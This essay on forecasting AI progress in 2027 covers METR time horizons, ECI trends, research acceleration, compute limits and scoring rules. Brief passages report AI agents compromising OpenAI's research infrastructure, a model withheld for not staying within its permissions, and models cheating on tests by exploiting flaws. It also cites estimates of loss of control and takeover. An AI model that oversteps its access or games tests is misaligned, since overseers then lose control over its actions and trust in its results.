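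OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, this ratio was below one. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, from November 2026, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two are a rough calculation, which assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length of the task doubles.

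| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the trend on METR's test. But it was only about two hours in October, while METR had measured roughly 16 hours for a model it tested in the spring. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved. It lies far outside the data, so its exact length is unreliable, but the pattern supports Ramez Naam's criticism that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

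iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so OpenAI's success rates could misstate the agents' improvement in either direction. The agents have improved more than the rates suggest if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and less if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

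Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers said most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, although one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

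OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but 1.7 is much closer to Kokotajlo's estimate than to the fourfold speed-up at Anthropic.

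The best check is whether the resulting models improve faster. iXBT reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original. Taken at face value, the difference is a 17% speed-up, in a period when agents went from a minor tool to doing several days of work for each day of human work. The agents' effect may take time to appear, since models released in the autumn partly reflect research done before agent use surged.

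A faster rise in the index in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that the research loop was responsible, because buying more chips has the same effect. The clearest evidence of the loop's effect would be training efficiency growing well over threefold a year while staff and chips grew at their usual rates. Companies publish little about the computing power behind recent models, so Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release these figures. Without the figures, the best public sign would be several companies staying above the old ECI trend for most of the year with no matching rise in computing power.

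The loop could also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz describes a "huge jump" by GPT-6.2 Astra on one such test, in which the model tries to cut the training time of a small language model. A speed-up limited to these tasks would raise many benchmark scores, and probably the ECI, but help less with messier work.

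### Limits on chips and power

Slower growth in computing power would lower the rate of progress itself. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more training compute and more efficient training have the same effect on capability, which gives a simple formula:

yearly ECI gain = 6.5 × (ln of the growth in efficiency + ln of the growth in training compute)

In the table, efficiency triples every year and only the growth in compute varies. The compute used per training run has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

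| Yearly growth in training compute | Points from compute | Points from efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 9.8 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| 3.3 times | 7.8 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| No growth | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The second row is close to the trend of 14 points a year. The pace in the first row can't last indefinitely, because the largest training runs would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

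The last two rows are probably too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. Some improvements may therefore be of little use until a company has enough chips, so a freeze in computing power would also reduce the gains from efficiency. The same limit could affect the research loop, since automated researchers could produce better methods faster than companies could build the data centres to use them.

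Existing orders make a sharp fall in growth unlikely in 2027. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues put the value of cancelled projects over three years at $85 billion, about a seventh of what Wiblin expects the industry to spend in 2026 alone. Data centres take a long time to build, so most of the effect will probably come after 2027.

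A shortage would be hard to detect from the ECI. If training compute grew twofold in a year instead of 3.3-fold, the index would rise by 3.3 points less, which is smaller than an ordinary shock of about 4 points. Forecasters should therefore look at computing power directly. If the largest training runs of 2027 are less than twice the size of those of 2026 and the price of renting chips keeps rising, a shortage is probably limiting growth. A fall in that price would suggest weaker demand instead. It would also help to check whether all the leading companies fall behind the trend together, since a single company may just have had a training run go wrong.

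### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. On 20 July, it shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra again because the model appeared to have dangerous hacking abilities.

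The restrictions clearly slowed work on Astra, but total computing hardly changed. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. The remaining 15% probably understates how much progress slowed, because research on weaker models may be less valuable, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

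Even a complete halt would have to last months to matter in a yearly forecast. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would lower the year's gain by about half a point. All the leading companies would have to stop for almost three and a half months to lower it by 4 points, the size of an ordinary yearly shock. If only one stopped, the others could still set new records.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra mainly delayed OpenAI's next release. OpenAI held the model back in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra almost two months later. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it cut off their internet access. Its best public score on the ECI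 rose by about 8 points between early September and late November, well above the trend, so there is no sign that the pauses left OpenAI behind. They may still have set it back, since nobody knows what it would have released otherwise.

Release dates matter because most forecasts resolve on public models. Suppose a company finishes training a model in October 2027 that would set a record by 5 points, but doesn't release it until February 2028. The public index for the end of 2027 would then be 5 points lower than if the company had released the model immediately. If the company used the model for its own research during a long delay, progress could look slow to the public just as the research loop was getting stronger inside the company.

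Forecasters could tell whether pauses only delay releases or slow research by dating models from the end of training, as METR could do for three unreleased Anthropic models. If pauses only delay releases, models will score on trend for the date their training ended, and the gap between training and release will grow. If pauses slow research, models will score below trend even when dated this way.

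On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would work inside the company. Their job is to assess how its models behave and how well it monitors and controls them, so they might not publish anything on the speed of research.

A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect than the pauses so far. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In such a slowdown, total training compute would have to fall or stay flat at several companies for at least a few months. If companies moved their chips to other models, as OpenAI did in August, much of the effect would disappear.

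### When a trend becomes unreadable

METR's time horizon may no longer be useful for forecasting. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on how the curve continues past the lengths tested.

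If a model solves 15 of 19 tasks that would each take a person about 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is about 74 hours. Solving one more task would raise that estimate by half, to about 111 hours. Both estimates are far longer than the tasks in the test.

Cheating makes this worse, because a model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts. The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecaster could therefore use the same model as evidence that progress had taken off, or that it had stalled since Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The counting method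 also determines whether the model has already met Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026.

How to count cheating depends on what someone wants to forecast. A company that needs the work done should count a cheating attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to finish the task without cheating, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability.

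The ECI could run into similar trouble as models approach the top of its harder benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored only slightly higher than the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on OpenAI's version of the index, although several other tests showed substantial differences between them. He thinks there are too few data points to tell whether the new models are on or above the trend. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but adding long tasks would be more expensive for METR. Having people complete 19 tasks of 160 hours each, just once, would take 3,040 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time.

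A trend becomes unreadable when reasonable ways of scoring the same model differ by more than the change being forecast. This is already true of METR's time horizon for one-year forecasts. The equivalent for the ECI in 2027 would be a new record score with a 90% interval wider than about 14 points, which is a full year of progress. If METR introduces a longer test, it should run some older models on both versions, because otherwise a sudden rise or fall in the horizon could come entirely from the change of test.

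## How should probability be divided between steady progress and dramatic change?

A forecaster who thinks 2027 could bring steady progress, a slowdown or a speed-up can forecast each case separately and then combine the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its case. The probabilities add up to 100%.

### Combining three cases

Suppose, for illustration, that the ECI would rise by 15 points in a year of steady progress, by 7 in a slowdown and by 30 in a speed-up. Suppose also that the actual rise in each case follows a bell curve around that value with a standard error of 5 points, close to what Farmer and Lafond's error formula gave for a one-year forecast. To get the chance of a rise above 25 points, the forecaster multiplies each case's weight by the chance of such a rise in that case, then adds the results.

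| Case | Weight | Expected rise | Chance of more than 25 points | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 70% | 15 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 7 | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| Speed-up | 15% | 30 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
| Total | 100% | | | 14.2% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from the speed-up, although it has only 15% of the weight. With weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance of a rise above 25 points falls to 6%, but the median only drops from 15.1 points to 14.4. Two forecasters can therefore have almost the same best guess for 2027 while one thinks a very large rise is more than twice as likely as the other does.

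The standard error matters much less here, since lowering it to 4 points or raising it to 6 only moves the chance between about 14% and 15%. But the size of the speed-up matters as much as its weight. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up across several companies was 1.4 times, which would mean a rise of about 20 points a year. Replacing 30 with 20 in the table lowers the chance of exceeding 25 points to 4%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates for Anthropic alone range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. At a normal pace of 14 points a year, that gives a rise of 15 to 41 points.

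Replacing the three cases with one wide bell curve would understate the chance of outcomes far from the trend, and more so the further out they are. A single curve with the same average and spread as this mixture gives almost the same chance of a rise above 25 points, but only a 1.0% chance of one above 35, compared with 2.4% for the mixture.

### Base rates and Laplace's rule

One way to set the weights is to ask how often each case has happened before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI, at least for automating software engineering, happen about once every ten years (roughly a 10% chance each year) rather than once every couple of years (roughly 40%). In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he argued that most routes to fully automated AI research before 2028 would need such a breakthrough.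 The historical studies of jumps in older technologies gave yearly rates that differed too much to settle the question.

Full automation of AI research has never happened, so its past frequency is zero, but a forecast of 0% would be far too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If an event has happened s times in n trials, then:

chance that it happens next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

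The rule follows from assuming that, before any trials, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives a probability of 1 / (n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. That probability depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting.

| Start of the count | Years without full automation | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that gave AI its name | 70 | 1.4% |
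| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 6.3% |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 4 | 16.7% |

Most years in the long count are weak evidence about 2027, and the short count has so little data that its result comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption.

Laplace's rule also gives the same probability to every event that has never happened. Cotra gave full automation of AI research in 2026 a 10% chance and an unrecoverable loss of control over AI only 0.5%, because she thought the second would mostly require the first. Laplace's rule gives both a 17% chance if we count from 2022. If the rule gives each of seven companies a 1 in 6 chance of being the first to automate AI research next year, the chances add up to 117%, which is impossible.

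The rule works better for broad cases, some of which have already happened. With three cases, the formula becomes (s + 1) / (n + 3), and the probabilities add up to 100%. Good ECI data cover about four years. Epoch AI found a speed-up in 2024, and nobody has found a lasting slowdown. The ECI record rose by about 20 points in 2026 instead of the usual 14, so that year could count as steady progress or as a speed-up. The table applies the formula with 2026 counted each way and compares the results with Greenblatt's base rate, using the expected rises from the example.

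| Source of the weights | Steady | Slowdown | Speed-up | Chance of more than 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's one breakthrough in ten years, with 15% for a slowdown | 75% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Four years of data, 2026 counted as steady | 57% | 14% | 29% | 25% |
| Four years of data, 2026 counted as a speed-up | 43% | 14% | 43% | 37% |

How we classify a single ambiguous year changes the answer by 12 percentage points. Counting also treats all speed-ups as equally large, though Epoch AI's estimates of the 2024 speed-up ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the measure. Base rates can rule out a 1% probability of a speed-up, and probably an 80% probability, but they leave a wide range in between.

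### What a known cause adds

A forecaster who understands what would cause a speed-up can do better than one who only counts past speed-ups. The leading candidate is the research loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, the cause will probably persist into 2027, and a speed-up deserves more weight than its past frequency suggests.

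The AI Futures Project used these figures to revise its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with METR's central estimate of 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If METR's figure for several companies replaces 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.3. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4% chance to 1.7 or more by November.

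In late 2025, Greenblatt also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The results of METR's investigation are surprisingly close to this estimate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while overall progress was up to twice as fast. These reports came from informal polls and interviews, so the true gain may be much smaller. If they are even roughly right, Greenblatt was wrong mainly about the timing, since he had expected engineers to be only 1.75 times as fast by December 2026.

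METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The research loop is therefore a good reason to assign more probability to a speed-up, but outsiders can't check how much more.

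### Long stories shrink

A detailed scenario can seem more believable than a bare prediction, because each event leads naturally to the next. But every added step makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all eight happen is:

0.8⁸ = 0.17, or 17%

This calculation assumes either that the steps are independent or that each 80% is the chance of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. If the 80% figures ignore what happened earlier and the steps tend to occur together, 17% is too low. Suppose 2027 is equally likely to be a fast year, in which each step has a 95% chance, or a slow year, in which each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the whole story has a 35% chance. If the steps always happened or failed together, the chance would be 80%.

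The calculation applies to the story as told. Its ending may be more likely, because other events could also lead to it. For example, a company could automate AI research in 2027 without China's government first merging the country's AI projects, although *AI 2027* includes both events. To estimate the probability of the ending, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen.

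Writing a scenario one step at a time can also make its dates too early. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 until they reached an ending. A commenter in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* points out that repeatedly choosing the most likely next event underestimates the most likely total time when delays are more common than early arrivals. Suppose a scenario has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking a year. Choosing the most likely time for each step gives a total of 12 months, but there is only a 6% chance that all four go that fast, and the most likely total is 24 months.

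In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member of the team suggests thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because his own median forecast and those of some colleagues were later. That leaves about a 20% chance of progress at least as fast. The particular events in the story, in that order, would be far less likely.

### Surprises accumulate

The opposite mistake is to dismiss unlikely events one at a time and conclude that nothing surprising will happen. If a forecaster lists 14 independent events and each has a 5% chance of happening next year, the chance of at least one is:

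1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51, or 51%

The year is then slightly more likely than not to contain a surprise, even though each one is unlikely. The apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 was one such surprise. A forecaster who lists enough unlikely events should expect a few of them to happen without any change in the overall trend.

Correlation between the 14 events lowers the chance that at least one happens. If the events are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 51%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that 2027 will be a wild year, in which each event has a 32% chance, while in a normal year each has a 2% chance. Each event still has a 5% chance overall, and the expected number of surprises is still 0.7, but the chance of at least one falls to 32% because the surprises are concentrated in the wild year. If all 14 events always happened together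 or not at all, the chance would be 5%.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organising a wedding for 100. She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected to get four out of five right in each list. If the ten predictions were independent, she would have an 11% chance of getting them all right. But they are correlated, positively within each list and negatively between them. If AI improves faster than she expected, her predictions in the first list will tend to be right and those in the second wrong, so an unexpected pace of progress will rarely make her right about all ten.

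### What a distant date implies about next year

Many forecasts concern AI decades from now, and a forecaster can convert them into a probability for a single year. If an event has a probability P of happening within T years and the chance is the same each year, then:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

If someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2050, spreading that chance evenly over the 24 years from the end of 2026 gives about 2% a year.

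A constant rate is wrong if next year's chance differs from a typical later year's. The chance might rise as AI gets closer to the required level. It might fall after 2030 if, as Wiblin expects, companies can't keep increasing their computing power as fast. The table shows what the same 40% chance by 2050 implies about 2027 under different assumptions.

| Yearly chance from 2027 to 2050 | Chance in 2027 |
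|---|---|
| Roughly doubles every five years | 0.3% |
| Stays the same | 2.1% |
| Roughly halves every five years | 6.6% |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. A forecast for 2050 is therefore only a very rough check on a forecast for 2027, unless the forecaster also explains when the chance is highest.

The conversion is more useful over a few years. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. If the yearly chance stayed constant from then on, this implied about a 33% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and Lifland's median of around 2030 implied about 22%. In November, both thought arrival in 2027 was likely. That was a big change, but smaller than "from 2030 to 2027" suggests, because a 2030 median already left a substantial chance of earlier arrival. If they had expected the yearly chance to rise, their earlier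 probabilities for 2027 were lower than these.

### Published probabilities for extreme milestones

Cotra's probabilities for the end of 2026 are among the clearest because she defined each milestone.

- **Research automation (10%).** If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its technical progress would slow by less than 25%.
- **Expert-dominating AI (5%).** An AI system pursues ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert in that field, with comparable time and money.
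- **Self-sufficient AI (2.5%).** If all humans died, AI systems and their machines could keep themselves running and grow in number indefinitely.
- **Unrecoverable loss of control (0.5%).** AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and even a highly coordinated effort by the US military couldn't stop them.

These four probabilities add up to 18%, but the chance of at least one milestone is only a little over 10%, since the last three would mostly happen after research automation. If each milestone depends on the one before it, Cotra's forecasts imply a 50% chance of expert-dominating AI once research is automated, a 50% chance of self-sufficiency after that, and a 20% chance of loss of control after that. The probabilities drop partly because of the year-end deadline, since a company that automated its research in November would have had little time to reach the next milestone.

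After Cotra published her 10% forecast, other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. By March, after seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought it was about right again. In Planned Obsolescence, she explained that she didn't go higher because AI still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity, and she thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out automation that year. With less than four weeks left, the event almost certainly won't happen, since people still direct the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that is the result we should usually see from a 10% forecast.

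Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts are similar once we account for their definitions and deadlines. Greenblatt gave 6% to "powerful AI", which has to automate most remote white-collar work as well as AI research. That is harder than the milestone to which Cotra gave 10%, and closer to her expert-dominating AI, to which she gave 5%. Greenblatt also allowed until the end of April 2027.

The numbers in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update are much higher. All six contributors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Cotra gave 5% to a similar milestone, but her forecast was for the previous year and came before METR's investigation.

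The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as one good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Cotra's test compares AI working alone to AI and people working together. Suppose AI alone would make 10 units of progress in a year, the best human team without AI would make 9, and people and AI together would make 20. This would meet the AI Futures Project's condition but not Cotra's, because firing the human staff would halve the pace.

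A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown must also be adjusted for the chance of one. If someone gives the milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown, and gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent it, their overall probability is 48%.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, were already bold at the end of 2025, giving a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to join a company like a new remote employee and work alone on a project for weeks. If the probability is the same in each of the two years, that is about 41% a year. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily be able to run a research programme, so their forecast contradicts Cotra's less directly than it appears to from the percentages alone.

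In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the AI Futures Project's update, Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Research automation | End of 2026 | 10% |
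| Cotra, January 2026 | Expert-dominating AI | End of 2026 | 5% |
| Greenblatt, late 2025 | Powerful AI | End of April 2027 | 6% |
| Ren and Khoja, December 2025 | AI that works like a remote employee | End of 2027 | 65% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 | likely |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% |
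| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | somewhat under 50% |

### Using expert disagreement

When experts disagree this much, the method of combining their forecasts affects the answer. Suppose one expert gives research automation in 2027 a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. The simple average is 32.5%. Another common method is to convert both to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 22%. The simple average is higher because it gives less weight to the first expert's confidence.

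Forecasts that agree may rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues use six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
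| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods aren't independent. They draw heavily on METR's report and on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in either could shift several dates at once. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

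Public forecasts also overrepresent people who have just changed their minds. Experts who read METR's report and kept their forecasts had less reason to write about it. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he now expects much faster progress within a year or two. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That figure has no date and depends on a condition, so a forecaster can't turn it into a probability for 2027.

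Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of research automation, they couldn't use it directly as the weight for a speed-up in the ECI example, because a dramatic change late in 2027 could look like steady progress on the index until 2028. Suppose a company automates its research at the end of August 2027, and the ECI then rises twice as fast as its usual 14 points a year. The index would gain only about 19 points over the whole of 2027.

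### Revising the weights

New evidence should raise the weight of the cases that made it more likely. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the new result in that case, then scales the weights to add up to 100%. In the example with starting weights of 70%, 15% and 15%, suppose that half of each case's expected rise comes in the first six months, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

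| Rise after six months | Steady | Slowdown | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 15 points | 33% | 0.3% | 67% |

A forecaster who initially gave a speed-up a 5% probability would increase that to 37% after seeing a 15-point rise. The starting probabilities still matter after half a year of data, though less than before.

Forecasters can also state in advance how they would revise their probabilities. Greenblatt said that he would raise his 6% for powerful AI to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI made research engineers at least three times as fast and usually completed tasks that take people several weeks. If he gave that outcome a 10% chance, his forecast would have to average 5% in all other cases to be consistent with his current 6%, because 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%.

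He later found that he had misjudged some of the evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. He had expected it to be about four times as long. But on ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons are only a third to half as long as on METR's tests. He raised his forecast for the pace of progress, but the shorter horizons on ordinary tasks are a reason to raise it less than the first finding alone would suggest.

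The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now expected time horizons to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. The large revision came less than three months later. Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described the acceleration. Forecasters who can predict which way the next report will move their forecasts should change them before it arrives.

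The November revision also shows how hard it is to learn from a result that was very unlikely under a model. To get the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date became later. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the original runs had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the forecast relies on a small and unusual group of runs.

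Another explanation is that the model was wrong. Suppose a forecaster initially gives that a 10% chance, and thinks a speed-up of 1.7 would have had a 40% chance if the model was wrong and a 4% chance if it was right. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should put the chance that the model was wrong at 53%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Until they reach one, the 2027 dates from their simpler methods deserve more weight than the February date, even though those methods mostly ignore further acceleration.

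## How can cautious and bold forecasters be scored fairly?

If one forecaster puts the chance that AI research is automated in 2027 at 5% and another puts it at 60%, neither will be simply right or wrong, because both allowed for either outcome. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on its probability and the outcome, and the average penalty over many forecasts shows who was more accurate.

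### The Brier score and the log score

Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(p) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Lower is better for both. Some researchers double the Brier score or reverse its sign, so readers should check the convention before comparing figures.

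Both scores are strictly proper, so forecasters get the lowest expected penalty only by stating what they believe. A penalty equal to the distance between p and y is not proper, because someone who believed an event had a 30% chance would do best by saying 0%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first tackling this problem, in 1950. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score.

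In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The table shows the penalties for each forecast.

| | 2.3% forecast | 8.6% forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.119 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0005 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Log score if it happens | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
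| Log score if it doesn't | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.067 |

AI did reach gold, so the bolder forecast gained 0.12 in Brier score and 1.3 in log score. If it hadn't, the cautious forecast would have gained far less. Over many such questions, the bolder forecaster comes out ahead if the events happen more often than this:

break-even rate = loss if it doesn't happen / (loss if it doesn't happen + gain if it does)

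That is 5.4% for the Brier score and 4.8% for the log score, or about one event in 20.

Between those two rates, which forecaster did better depends on the score. If two events happen out of 38 (5.3%), for example, the cautious forecaster wins on the Brier score and the bold one wins on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* found that conclusions about forecasts of world events varied greatly with the rule. Forecasters should therefore agree on a score before they know the results.

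### Why 0% is ruinous

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens 10% of the time. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. The first has an average Brier score of 0.1 and the second has 0.1125. Lower is better, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible wins. Jewson thinks this result is clearly wrong and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score.

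The result follows because, on average, a wrong probability worsens the Brier score by the square of its distance from the true rate. When the true rate is 10%, a forecast of 0% is off by 10 percentage points and a forecast of 25% is off by 15. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that when an event's true chance is below half, a forecast of 0% scores better than any forecast more than twice the true chance.

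Under the log score, a forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite penalty, because −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. The forecaster's average score then stays infinite, however accurate later forecasts are. Serafini and colleagues suggest that this harshness may suit warning systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit settings where overconfidence is less dangerous.

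In the earlier example with 38 questions, the no-change rule gave every event 0% and still had a better Brier score than the forecaster. Under the log score, the forecaster's total penalty is 16.8 and the rule's is infinite. If the rule assigns every event 1% instead, its penalty is 18.8, which is still worse than the forecaster's, but at 2% its penalty is 16.3, which is better. Anyone who compares people with a no-change rule under the log score has to choose a minimum probability for the rule, and that choice can decide which scores better.

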